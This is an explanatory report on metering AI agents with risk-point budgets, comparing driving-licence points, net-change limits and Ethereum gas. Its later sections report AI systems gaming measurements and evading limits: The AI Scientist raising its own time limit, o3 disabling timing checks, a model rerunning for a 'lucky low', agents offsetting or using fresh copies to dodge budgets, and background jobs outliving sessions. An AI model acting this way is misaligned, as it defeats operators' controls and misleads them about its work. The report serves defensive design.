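Iyer and Suresh Babu had two people label every tool independently and used the higher label when the two disagreed, as they did over a calendar tool that could move a legal deadline. This rule suits their software, where a higher label only adds an authorization step, but in a budget, an action assigned too many points uses up points that valid work needs.

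Tool makers could supply the weights instead. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive, but treats the labels as hints. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the labels too coarse to show what a call does. A gateway that relied on them would also let vendors influence the weights of their own tools.

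A language model can assign risk points to many tools quickly. Du and colleagues use one to label which tools write data or contact outsiders, and a person could review that list before any agent runs. Pan and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to score each tool call as it happens. Because the score takes the call's arguments into account, it can distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one, but those arguments may include text from an attacker who wants a low score. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, avoids this weakness in its running score of user requests by using preset severity tiers and amount thresholds instead of a language model.

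Pan and colleagues tested how much scoring errors matter by changing 10% of the scores at random. The attack success rate barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.6%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples. The test doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a scorer that always underrates the same tool.

Cheng and colleagues treat their probabilities as guesses that an organisation should adjust with experience, while keeping the ranking of accesses fixed. The refund company could record the points it charges for each kind of action and what the mistakes cost. If mistakes in emails cost $50 per point charged and mistakes in edits cost $5, the weight for emails is ten times too low relative to the weight for edits.

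This works for small, frequent harms. For rare ones there is too little data, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that attackers work to make past rates useless. If an agent has shared 1,000 files without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a leak costs $100,000, the expected loss per file shared could be anything up to $300. At $5 a point, the company can't tell from its records whether to charge 0 points or 60 for sharing a file.

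Replaying known incidents can expose some of the remaining errors. The company could score the three steps from the *DreamGuard* example with its table, find that they use only 5 of its 20 points, and add a rule for public links before an agent publishes a confidential file.

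## Driving licence points as a precedent

Road authorities have used weighted points for much longer than software developers have. Under a points scheme, each traffic offence adds points to a driver's record, and a driver who collects too many within a set period temporarily loses the licence. American drivers got the first such licences in 1947, according to *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* (Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet, 2012). By 2012, 44 countries had a scheme, according to *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012).

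Drivers get licence points only for offences, and only when the police or a camera catches them. A careful driver can go a lifetime without any, whereas the support agent uses up risk points every time it sends an email.

### Britain, Germany and California

Auto Express' *UK driving licence penalty points explained* lists penalties in Great Britain of 3 points for driving with defective brakes, 6 to 8 for driving uninsured and 5 to 10 for leaving the scene of an accident. A driver who gets 12 points within three years faces a six-month ban, according to the government guide *Driving disqualifications*. A second ban within three years lasts a year, and a third lasts two years. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts, adds that an earlier ban counts only if it was for at least 56 days.

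New British drivers get half the allowance. According to the government guide *Penalty points (endorsements)*, a driver who gets 6 points within two years of passing the test loses their licence and has to pass the theory and practical tests again. Most points stay on the record for four years but count towards a ban for only three, so a driver can have more than 12 on record and still drive legally. No course or period of clean driving removes points early.

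In Germany, an offence adds one, two or three points depending on its type and severity, according to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal agency that keeps the register. A driver who reaches eight points loses the licence, according to the town government of Gerlingen. ADAC, a motoring club, says the driver must then wait at least six months and pass an assessment of fitness to drive before getting a new one. Drivers with up to five points can remove one by attending a seminar, but only once in five years.

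In Germany, every point counts until it expires, with no separate window. Points last two and a half years for a one-point offence, five years for a two-point offence and ten years for a three-point offence, according to FIM Portal, a government database of public services. A two-point offence takes up four times as much of a driver's allowance over time as a one-point offence, because it has twice the points and they last twice as long.

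California has three windows at once. Speeding adds one point, and reckless driving or a hit-and-run adds two. California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)* multiplies the points by 1.5 for offences in vehicles that need a commercial licence. The California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, then compares the total with these limits:

| Response | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
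|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Notice of intent to suspend | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Probation and suspension | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |

A driver who gets a one-point ticket every five months never has more than three points in any 12 months or five in any 24, but the eighth ticket, in month 35, triggers a suspension. A limit of four points in 12 months would never trigger one on its own, while a limit of eight points in 36 months would allow seven one-point tickets in a single week.

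The suspension lasts six months and is part of a one-year probation, during which any further offence with points brings another six months. Reaching the limit only creates a presumption of negligence, which the driver can contest at a hearing. Drivers can also keep one point off their record every 18 months by attending traffic school, according to Shouse Law Group, a law firm.

### What happened on the roads

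Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño combined 70 estimates from 26 studies in 11 countries. On average, introducing a points scheme reduced accidents, deaths and injuries by 15 to 20% and offences and risky driving by about 30%, and the effect lasted about 16 months. They attribute the fading to weak enforcement, and cite a study from the United Arab Emirates that found no significant effect on speeding because the police had no effective way to monitor it.

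These averages are probably too favourable. When Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño plotted the estimates against their precision, the plots were lopsided, which suggests that studies finding little or no effect were less likely to be published. Their formula also seems to average the logarithms of the percentage reductions, and because zero has no logarithm, it would have to leave out any study that found no reduction.

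The 16 months may be too short, however, because some studies' data ended while the effect was still present. Spain introduced its scheme in July 2006, and a study with data up to the end of 2007 is listed with an effect of 18 months, the whole period it covered. Another Spanish study, with data up to 2009, found that the effect lasted throughout. In other places the effect did fade quickly. Deaths in the Czech Republic fell by about 30%, but only for three months.

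A later review, *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025), found smaller reductions, of 10% in deaths and 9% in injuries. Ten of its 26 studies came from Spain, and only two followed the same people over time.

A fall in road deaths after a points scheme starts is weak evidence that the scheme caused it. Murcia Today's *Spain's points-based driving licence turns 20* (2026) reports that annual road deaths in Spain fell from nearly 4,500 to under 1,800 in the scheme's first 20 years. But Dionne and colleagues report that road deaths in France fell by 48% between 2000 and 2009, and France had introduced points in 1992.

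In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011), Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues followed about 40,000 individual licence holders in Quebec from 1983 to 1996. Points there expire after two years, and the limit was 12 until 1990 and 15 afterwards. Drivers with many points tend to be those who offend often, so their rate of new offences should be higher. But if drivers fear losing their licence, they should drive more carefully as their points add up.

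Up to seven points, drivers with more points offended more, mainly because worse drivers collect more points. Drivers with seven points committed 2.65 times as many offences as similar drivers with none. Beyond seven, the rate fell, and a driver who went from seven points to nine offended 19% less. The threat of suspension probably reduced offending by more than 19%, because drivers with nine points would otherwise be expected to offend more than drivers with seven. Quebec also sends drivers a warning letter when they pass seven points, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the approaching limit.

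The results for accidents were weaker. The estimated accident rate kept rising up to ten points. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that drivers near the limit may have watched out for radars without otherwise changing how they drove. The researchers also could not tell which accidents were the driver's fault, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Their best-known result, a 15% drop in offences, followed a December 1992 reform that tied insurance premiums to points, so it is not an effect of the licence limit. There was no control group, since one public insurer covered every driver in the province. The reform added only about $12 to the average cost of an offence, on top of an average fine of $130, so other changes may have contributed.

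### Why forgiving points can make drivers more careful

*Point-record driving licence and road safety* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2007) models how a rational driver responds to a points limit. Pinquet and colleagues extended the model by letting the driver choose any level of care. Let *e* be the effort and time the driver puts into care, and *λ*(*e*) the rate of offences, which falls as *e* rises. Let Δ be how much worse off one more offence would leave the driver by bringing the loss of the licence closer. The driver chooses the *e* that minimises *e* + *λ*(*e*) × Δ, so a larger Δ leads to more care. If points never expire, Δ grows with every point, and drivers become more careful as they approach the limit.

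However, if points never expire, every driver who offends now and then will eventually lose the licence, so driving carefully only postpones the loss. A careful driver can avoid it if a clean period wipes the record.

In an invented example, a driver permanently loses the licence at the second offence, which is equivalent to losing $10,000. The example assumes that the driver commits offences at a constant average rate of one every five years and discounts future losses by 5% a year. After the first offence, the expected loss from the next one is worth 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 80% of the full loss, or $8,000 today.

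Without forgiveness, a driver with one offence expects a loss worth $8,000, so a second offence costs only $2,000 more. A driver with a clean record expects a loss worth 80% of $8,000, or $6,400, so a first offence costs $1,600. The right-hand column shows what each offence costs if three years without one wipe the record.

| Driver's record | Cost of an offence if points never expire | Cost if three clean years wipe the record |
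|---|---|---|
| Clean | $1,600 | $1,360 |
| One offence, just committed | $2,000 | $3,210 |
| One offence, almost three years ago | $2,000 | $4,570 |

Forgiveness more than doubles the stakes for a driver whose record is about to be wiped. Once it is wiped, the stakes drop to $1,360, less than they would be without forgiveness. Dionne and colleagues prove more generally that the incentive to drive carefully grows with every month of clean driving and drops sharply when the points disappear.

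Forgiving points rewards careful driving only if forgiveness depends on good conduct. In Quebec, each offence expires after two years whatever the driver does in the meantime, so drivers should become less careful as their old points approach expiry and more careful again after a new offence. Under Germany's old rules, new offences could delay the expiry of old ones. A 2013 federal government bill replaced this with fixed periods because the old rules were complicated and hard to follow. The change simplified the scheme but removed some of the incentive to drive carefully.

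Luxembourg restores all 12 points after three consecutive years without an offence, according to the government guide *Points-based driving licence* on Guichet.lu. Time spent under a driving ban doesn't count towards the three years, since someone who isn't driving hasn't shown that they drive safely. An operator who lets an agent earn back capacity through good conduct should likewise exclude hours when the agent had nothing to do.

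### What carries over to agents

Bourgeon and Picard distinguish two effects of a points limit. Taking away the licence keeps dangerous drivers off the road, and the threat of losing it deters most other drivers from offending. The first effect is stronger for agents, because a banned driver can still drive, but an agent can't make a tool call that the gateway refuses.

The deterrent effect of licence points mostly doesn't carry over to agents. A driver who loses their licence may be unable to get to work, but an agent has no life outside its task, and the company can replace it with a fresh copy in seconds. Telling an agent how much budget remains may still change its behaviour, but not always as intended. For example, the models that Lamb and colleagues trained packed more requests into each step.

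The road studies mainly measure deterrence. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño cite research from Italy that found an effect before the scheme came into force, when nobody could have lost a licence through it. In Quebec, only 1.4% of drivers were past the seven points at which the threat began to have an effect. A 15 to 20% fall in accidents therefore doesn't show what a budget would achieve with agents, because a budget works by refusing the next action, whether or not the agent is deterred.

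The threat could still work on people. If reaching a limit takes the support agent offline for a day, employees have to handle its 200 tickets, so the company has a reason to fix the faulty instruction quickly.

Several design features don't depend on deterrence. Overlapping windows like California's would catch a slow loss that the daily refund ceiling misses. Suppose the agent misreads a policy and pays out $900 a day in bad refunds. The total never reaches the ceiling of $1,000 in 24 hours, so the loss could go on for months. A second ceiling of $4,000 over seven days would stop it on the fifth day. *AESP* already keeps several totals at once in this way.

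The German rule that points for more serious offences last longer would suit risk points. Suppose the agent has a ceiling of 20 points, an edit uses 1 point and a deletion uses 4. If all points expire after 24 hours, the agent can delete five records a day, or 35 a week. If points for deletions expire after seven days instead, it can delete only five a week. But those five deletions would use up the whole ceiling, and the agent couldn't edit any records until the points from the first one expired. The company would need a higher ceiling or a separate one for deletions.

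The company could also copy Britain's lower limit for new drivers by halving the refund ceiling to $500 for the first few weeks after it switches to a new model or rewrites the agent's instructions. Just as California sends drivers warning letters, the company could alert an employee at $500 and $750, so that someone can look into the refunds before customers have to wait.

Licence schemes are too slow for agents. A suspension order in California takes effect 34 days after the department mails it, and the accounting agent made 15,000 calls in under an hour. Drivers also get points only after somebody has established an offence. A company could copy this by giving its agent a point for every refund that an employee later finds to be wrong, and taking it offline at four points. That would expose a badly instructed agent whose totals look normal, but the company would still need the refund ceiling,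 because the bad refunds would go out before anyone found them.

### Drivers who take someone else's points

Points belong to a person, but a speed camera photographs a car, so the owner can name somebody else as the driver. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño describe black markets in which people who rarely drive are paid to take the blame for others' offences. Techdirt's *French Drivers Renting Out Their Driving History Online* (2007) covered such offers in France. According to The Connexion, French senator Alain Fouché later argued that returning the point for a minor offence after six months instead of a year would discourage this trade. Drivers who get their points back sooner have less reason to pay someone to take them.

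Agents could evade a limit more easily than drivers can. The gateway usually receives a name or a credential and can't distinguish between copies of the agent using it. If the support agent has used up its points, another agent with a clean record can finish the job, and nobody has to be paid to take the blame. The company would do better to attach the points to something an agent can't create for itself, such as the bank account used for refunds.

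## Counting actions or measuring net change

Suppose the support agent misreads a message from the warehouse and changes the delivery address on 300 customer records. An hour later it finds the mistake and changes all 300 back. The gross count of actions is 600, but the net change to the records is zero. The company could cap either number, or the number of distinct records touched, which is 300.

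| What the agent does | Gross count of writes | Distinct records | Net change in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits 300 records, then reverses every edit | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Edits one record 300 times, ending with a new value | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes 10,000 records with one command | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deletes 600 accounts and creates 600 others | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The last row shows why software has to work out net change record by record. The company has as many accounts as before, but 600 customers have lost theirs.

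A gross count can hinder repairs. With a ceiling of 400 writes a day, the agent could make its 300 wrong edits but reverse only 100 before the gateway stopped it, leaving 200 customers with the wrong address. Under a ceiling on net change, each reversal frees capacity, so the agent could finish the repair.

### Measuring the difference

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its software saves the state of the copy before and after the agent runs, then sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records. It ignores certain fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update. One task asks the agent to find two copies of a file, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. If the agent also deletes a third file, the comparison shows the deletion whichever commands the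 agent used, and the agent fails.

Each test runs in a separate copy, so the agent caused every difference. In a live system, employees and other programs write to the same records. If 450 customer records differ between morning and evening, the company can't tell from the two snapshots whether the agent changed all of them or only 50.

The gateway can measure an agent's net change by saving the old and new values at each write, then counting the records whose value before the agent's first write differs from the value after its last. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for returning agents to earlier states that does part of this. When an agent changes a database, the system saves the original rows within the same transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. In the paper's tests on system and database administration, managing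 state this way added 1 to 3% to the time agents needed.

An agent's net change can be zero even when it has overwritten someone else's edit. Suppose the agent replaces a customer's old address with a wrong one, and an employee then enters the correct address. If the agent later reverses its whole batch, it restores the old address and erases the employee's correction. Its net change is zero because the record held the same value before its first write and after its last. The agent can prevent this by checking, before it reverses a change, that the record still holds the value it wrote.

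Measuring after the fact also comes too late to prevent anything. For many changes, the gateway can get a planned difference instead, by having the database carry out a command inside a transaction, counting the affected records and cancelling the transaction if there are too many. This finds records that the request doesn't mention. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBEBENCH*, sort actions into four levels by comparing the state before and after:

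| Level | What the action changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| L1 | One item that the action names | Editing one customer's address |
| L2 | Two or more items, all of which the action names | Editing 30 listed customers |
| L3 | At least one item that the action doesn't name | Deleting one customer, which also deletes that customer's 40 orders |

A gateway that reads only the request would count the L3 deletion as one record, but the net change is 41 records. The levels still can't replace a count, because editing two listed customers and editing 2,000 are both L2.

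A language model's prediction of the difference is a poor substitute for getting it from the database. Saban and colleagues gave 20 models the history of a session and a final action, and asked for the system's response. The best, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.57% of the 1,632 items. The average across models fell from 43% at L0 to 5% at L3, but that drop is weak evidence about hidden side effects because almost all the L3 items were long audits labeled L3 by design. Among the 638 items whose level came from an actual comparison, success did not decline steadily with level, and only 24 of those items were L3.

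Comparing snapshots misses any change outside them. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies code changes that pass every test in their own repository but break other programs that depend on it. The paper calls the broken components the blast set. On simulated systems, the paper's trained model predicted blast sets with an F1 score of 0.571, where 1 is a perfect prediction and both missed breakages and false alarms lower the score. Predictions made by following the recorded dependencies scored 0.431. An operator who measures the net change in one repository would therefore need to run tests elsewhere to find the rest of the damage.

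### How retries inflate a gross count

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared agents that write their own terminal commands with agents that choose from a fixed set of tools. The researchers tested both kinds with four models on 729 tasks across three business platforms, then checked every request that could have changed something.

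| | Terminal agents | Agents with fixed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Writes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Share of writes the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Tasks with two or more writes to one endpoint | 61.8% | 20.2% |

Bechard and colleagues attributed the extra volume to retries because of the high share of refusals and the repeated writes to the same endpoint, an address on the platform that accepts one type of request, such as creating a support ticket. For example, a terminal agent might send a badly formatted request, get an error and send a corrected version.

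On the raw count, the terminal agents look 2.7 times as active. Excluding refused requests, they made about 2.3 writes per task, against 1.2 for the other agents. They also completed more tasks, roughly 76% against 37% on average, so both kinds made about three accepted writes per completed task. A ceiling on raw writes would have stopped the terminal agents much sooner, mostly because of formatting errors and because they completed more tasks.

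Few of the extra writes had unwanted effects. On 200 tasks that asked for a single new record, the terminal agents created a duplicate twice and the others never did. On tasks that asked only for information, the terminal agents wrote something in 9 of 465 runs and the others in 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the task was to read a news feed's access token, but three of the four models tried to replace it.

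The audit covers what the agents requested and how the platforms responded, but it doesn't compare the final states. It also leaves out agents that work through a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as a click that opens a menu. A low count of writes doesn't show that an agent changed little. On 12 tasks, the most common write by agents with fixed tools was creating a server-side script, which can run any code the agent's credentials allow, so one such write could change thousands of records.

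*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks, counts only writes that succeed and change something. That rule removes the inflation, but it would hide a loop of failing calls like the accounting agent's. An operator who adopts it should set a separate limit on refused attempts.

### Two net limits in use

Many companies keep a directory of employee accounts on their own servers and copy it to Microsoft's cloud with a program called Entra Connect. The program compares the two directories and prepares a list of changes to export. If the list contains more than 500 deletions, Microsoft by default stops the export before deleting any accounts and emails an administrator. The administrator can inspect the list and, if the deletions are intended, switch off the protection for one export or raise the threshold. Such deletions often occur because somebody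 renamed a department's folder, which removed every account in it from the set the program copies.

Suppose the renamed folder holds 3,000 accounts. A running count of deletions with a ceiling of 500 would let the program delete 500 people's accounts before it stopped, while a limit on the planned difference would stop it before it deleted any. Changes that cancel out also don't count toward the limit on the planned difference, so if an employee removes 600 accounts by mistake and restores them before the next export, nobody has to intervene.

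Entra Connect applies its deletion limit to each export separately. The program runs every 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *How to prevent accidental deletions*, so a fault that removed 500 accounts in every run would delete 24,000 a day without an alert. The company would also need a cumulative budget to catch it.

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, has a different kind of net limit. It runs several copies of an application, called pods, and a PodDisruptionBudget sets how many must stay available or how many may be down at once. The Kubernetes documentation suggests keeping 90% available for a web front end that stores no data. With ten pods, an agent emptying machines for maintenance can then take down one pod at a time and must wait for its replacement before taking down the next. It might replace all ten in an afternoon, a gross count of ten, while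 the application is never more than one pod short.

A limit on net change can be applied without knowing who caused the change. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* distinguishes voluntary disruptions, such as maintenance, from involuntary ones, such as a hardware failure. A disruption budget can't prevent involuntary disruptions, but they count against it. *Kubernetes PodDisruptionBudgets*, a guide for administrators, explains that a crash on one machine can therefore block maintenance on another until replacements are running. Damage the agent didn't cause thus counts against its budget, which makes sense here because users lose the same capacity whoever took the pods down.

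Kubernetes rounds percentages up, which matters when there are few pods. With seven pods, a minimum of 90% available means 6.3, which becomes seven, so the agent can't take down any. Allowing 10% to be unavailable means 0.7, which becomes one, so it can take down one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting pods directly bypasses the limit, so an operator also has to deny the agent permission to do that.

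### Harm that a difference of zero hides

An agent can read and leak 500 customers' files without changing the database. If it sends an email and then deletes it from the sent folder, the net change is also zero. Restoring a calendar entry doesn't recall the invitations that went out when the agent moved it.

Unauthorized writes are often visible outside the company. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 tasks each, and 15.2% of the runs included at least one write the user hadn't authorized. In half of those runs (169 of 337), outsiders could see an unauthorized write, such as a reply to a customer. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where the test treats any write before a clarifying question as unauthorized. Unauthorized writes also occurred in 4.1% of the runs that met the user's goal on unambiguous tasks.

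Net change also misses churn, the harm that changes do before they are reversed. If the warehouse ships parcels during the hour when 300 addresses are wrong, those parcels go to the wrong places, and correcting the records doesn't bring them back.

A disputed outage at Amazon shows how much harm a measure of net change might miss. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" of a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. Neither account describes the environment after the outage. If the agent rebuilt it as it had been, comparing the environment before and after would show almost no change, despite 13 hours of downtime.

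More frequent snapshots detect more churn. Comparing the customer records once a day would miss the 300 wrong addresses, while comparing them every ten minutes would show 300 changes and later 300 reversals. With a snapshot after every action, the differences add up to 600, the same as the gross count of edits.

### Undoing good work to stay under the limit

A ceiling on net change can reward an agent for undoing changes that people wanted. Suppose the support agent may leave at most 200 customer records changed per day and has already corrected 200 addresses. It could make room for the next correction by putting an old, wrong address back on another customer's record, and it could repeat this all day without the net total passing 200.

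AI safety researchers ran into this incentive well before companies gave language models access to their databases. To stop agents trained on rewards from causing side effects, they proposed subtracting a penalty for how far the agent moved the world from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases the penalty on how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can't restore it. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals.

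The 2018 paper names three bad incentives that a poor baseline or measure can create. An agent may interfere with changes that others would have made, offset its own effects, or face no larger penalty for doing more damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) illustrates offsetting with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline.

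One remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than comparing the whole outcome with a world in which the agent never acted. Past effects then become part of the baseline, so undoing them earns nothing. But the agent also loses its reason to undo effects that are about to do harm, for example by closing a door it has opened. The 2018 paper adds that the agent receives no penalty for side effects that would still happen if it stopped acting. The 2021 paper concludes that offsetting is still unsolved, because a good baseline would have to discourage putting the vase back but encourage closing the door.

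Recent tests of language-model agents avoid this problem by listing the wanted changes for each task. In *Agent-Diff*, an agent that undoes its own work fails because the expected change is missing. A company can't write such a list for 200 customer tickets a day, but it can return capacity only when an employee orders a reversal or a fixed rule requires one. The vase example concerns agents trained on rewards, and it's uncertain how often a language model would evade a ceiling this way. The restriction adds little work, since an employee who finds 300 wrong addresses can order the repair in one step.

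### Choosing the measure

A limit on net change is better than a limit on the number of actions when restoring the earlier state would remove the harm and the software can calculate the change in advance, as with Entra Connect's deletions. It stops a bulk change before anything happens, doesn't count failed attempts and still allows repairs.

If the harm happens when the agent acts, the operator needs a gross count. That applies to emails, disclosures, restarts and paid calls. It also applies to refunds, because a customer who has received $50 by mistake may not give it back. The $1,000 ceiling should therefore count every refund the company pays, even if the agent later tries to charge the customer again.

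Reversible changes that do harm while they last need both a net and a gross ceiling. For customer records, the company could allow a net change of 200 records and a gross total of 600 accepted writes a day. The net ceiling would block a single command that edits 10,000 records. If the agent kept switching the same 200 addresses back and forth, the net change would never pass 200, but the gross ceiling would stop it after it had switched them all three times. If an employee found that all 200 changes were wrong, the agent would still have 400 writes left to reverse them.

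## What the unit misses: unmetered resources and gaming

The support agent now has ceilings on refunds and on changes to customer records. It can still waive delivery fees, which costs the company money and adds to neither total. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about central banks that tried to steer the economy by money supply statistics.

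A cumulative budget can fail when the agent uses something that no meter covers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI controller that kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The training objective didn't count the mechanical strain this put on the machine. The engineers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it.

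In the second case, the agent improves the metered number without reducing the harm. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the model's notes from a task where it was trying to lower a measurement. The model ran the same program repeatedly and wrote "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". Similarly, a bulk request that changes 200 records but counts as one call keeps the metered number low without reducing the harm.

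The company can fix the fee waivers by metering them, but lowering the ceiling on calls would make the bulk requests more attractive.

### How a tight ceiling can make an agent less careful

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. Suppose the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, and the employer pays a bonus for the first task. The worker then puts all their effort into that task, because the second is just as burdensome and earns nothing. If the employer needs both tasks done, a fixed wage is better, even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

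A ceiling on calls has a similar effect, because an agent needs calls both to do its work and to check it. Suppose the support agent must correct 300 addresses using a rule it inferred from a warehouse message, and the rule has a 5% chance of being wrong. A check after each step would reveal a mistake.

| Plan | Calls used | Records damaged if the rule is wrong | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
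| Edit one record, check it, continue | 600 | 1 | 0.05 records |
| Edit 30 records, check them, continue | 20 | 30 | 1.5 records |
| Edit all 300 with one script | 1 | 300 | 15 records |

A ceiling of 1,000 calls allows any of these plans, but with a ceiling of 15, only the script finishes the job. A company that lowered the ceiling to be safe could therefore raise the expected damage from 0.05 records to 15. Under a ceiling on distinct records, all three plans use 300 units, so the agent has no reason to skip the checks.

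Agents also write scripts when they have no budget ceiling. The terminal agents that Bechard and colleagues tested often scripted repetitive operations, with good reason. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal agents completed 72.7% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.56, while agents that clicked through a web browser completed 72.2% at $3.29. A script is therefore weak evidence that an agent is gaming its budget. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that researchers who count a bundled routine as one step also report how many steps it contains and what they cost. Operators could log the same figures.

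Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks and another gets the rest. The company could have one agent issue refunds under a tight ceiling and another, with no power to move money, answer open-ended complaints.

### What agent budgets often leave out

Every refund above the ceiling goes to an employee, so the ceiling uses up employees' attention. If the agent passed on 180 of its 200 tickets, one employee working eight hours would have two minutes and 40 seconds for each. The employee would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the ceiling would then offer little protection. The company should therefore also limit the number of requests in the queue and have the agent stop when the queue is full.

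Customers' time is even easier to overlook. If the agent asks 300 customers to confirm their address and each spends five minutes on it, they lose 25 hours in total. A message budget counts these 300 emails the same as 300 delivery notices that need no reply.

Some of what an agent leaves behind keeps having effects after its budget has closed. If the agent writes in its notes for later sessions that damaged parcels always qualify for a refund, that single write affects every refund decision from then on. Saved files can also fill a disk over months while each day's total looks normal.

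Background jobs can outlive the session that started them. In *Token/Request usage after responding to “AskQuestion” or after session end*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains that processes still running at the end of a session trigger new requests to the agent when they stop, using 10 to 30 requests a day from an allowance of 500. Another user reports in *Disable Background Tasks* that the agent started more than 620 tests in the background, unasked, and used over 10% of the user's allowance within 20 minutes. These are single complaints. The provider's meter counted the extra work in both cases, but a budget that ended with the session would have missed the requests in the first.

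The gateway also can't track what another company's service does in response to a call. One request to a marketing service might send 50,000 messages, and one to another firm's agent might start a long chain of work. Some model providers bill for reasoning they don't show.

Shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer's operating system, are the hardest to meter because one command can do almost anything. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined one coding agent's tools and found that it could still achieve five of ten effects through the shell after every dedicated tool for them was removed. Shell commands can also have unintended side effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose file searches got stuck and piled up until every command hung. The model then tried to kill every process it had permission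 to kill, but that command also timed out. A call meter would have counted each search as one ordinary call.

### Ethereum's gas

The best documented attempt to meter everything a program does comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers all run the same programs and keep the same records. Every operation uses an assigned amount of a unit called gas. The sender of a transaction pays for the gas it uses, and each block of transactions has a gas limit, which works much like an agent's cumulative budget.

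In September 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum by exploiting an operation priced far too low. Looking up the size of another program's code cost 20 gas, but it made computers across the network read from their disks. The attackers' transactions did this about 50,000 times per block, and some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check, although new blocks normally arrived about every 15 seconds. In an upgrade that October, Ethereum's developers raised the price to 700 gas. This raised the cost of 50,000 lookups from one million gas to 35 million, far more than a block could hold at the time.

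In the same weeks, attackers used another underpriced operation to create about 19 million empty accounts, which the network's computers then had to store. The October upgrade raised the price of that operation too, which stopped further abuse but did not remove the existing accounts. The network could delete them only after another upgrade in November.

The developers had to keep revising prices because the resources each operation used changed as the stored data grew. Reading a stored value cost 50 gas before the attacks, 200 after them and 800 from December 2019. Since April 2021, the first read of a value in a transaction has cost 2,100. Ethereum also refunded some gas when a program deleted stored data, so users filled storage with junk when gas was cheap and deleted it when gas was expensive. The developers cut these refunds in August 2021.

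Even with the revised prices, the gas a program used had little correlation with its use of processor time and memory, as Daniel Pérez and Benjamin Livshits showed in *Broken Metre* (2020). A search program they built found combinations of operations that ran unusually slowly for their gas. Containers, the isolated environments in which many agents run, have a similar gap. Gao and colleagues found in *Houdini's Escape* (2019) that a container could make the Linux operating system do work that didn't count towards the container's limits.

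Like Ethereum's gas schedule, a table of risk points sets how much each action counts against a budget, so the company should expect to revise it. Unlike Ethereum, which has to run any program that somebody pays for, a gateway can refuse any action that has no points assigned yet.

### Agents that change their own limits

An agent that can raise its own limit doesn't need to find resources the budget fails to measure. In 2024, researchers built The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. When its experiments exceeded the two-hour limit for a run, the system tried to change the limit in its code to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that made its program start itself again and again until it crashed. Dharna and colleagues, some of whom built the system, say such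 attempts were easy to spot and patch.

Later models have interfered with the measurement instead. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model switched off the synchronisation that the scoring software needed to measure the real running time, and returned an answer that the software had already computed. On rare occasions, human testers on METR's tasks did something similar by not starting their clock on time.

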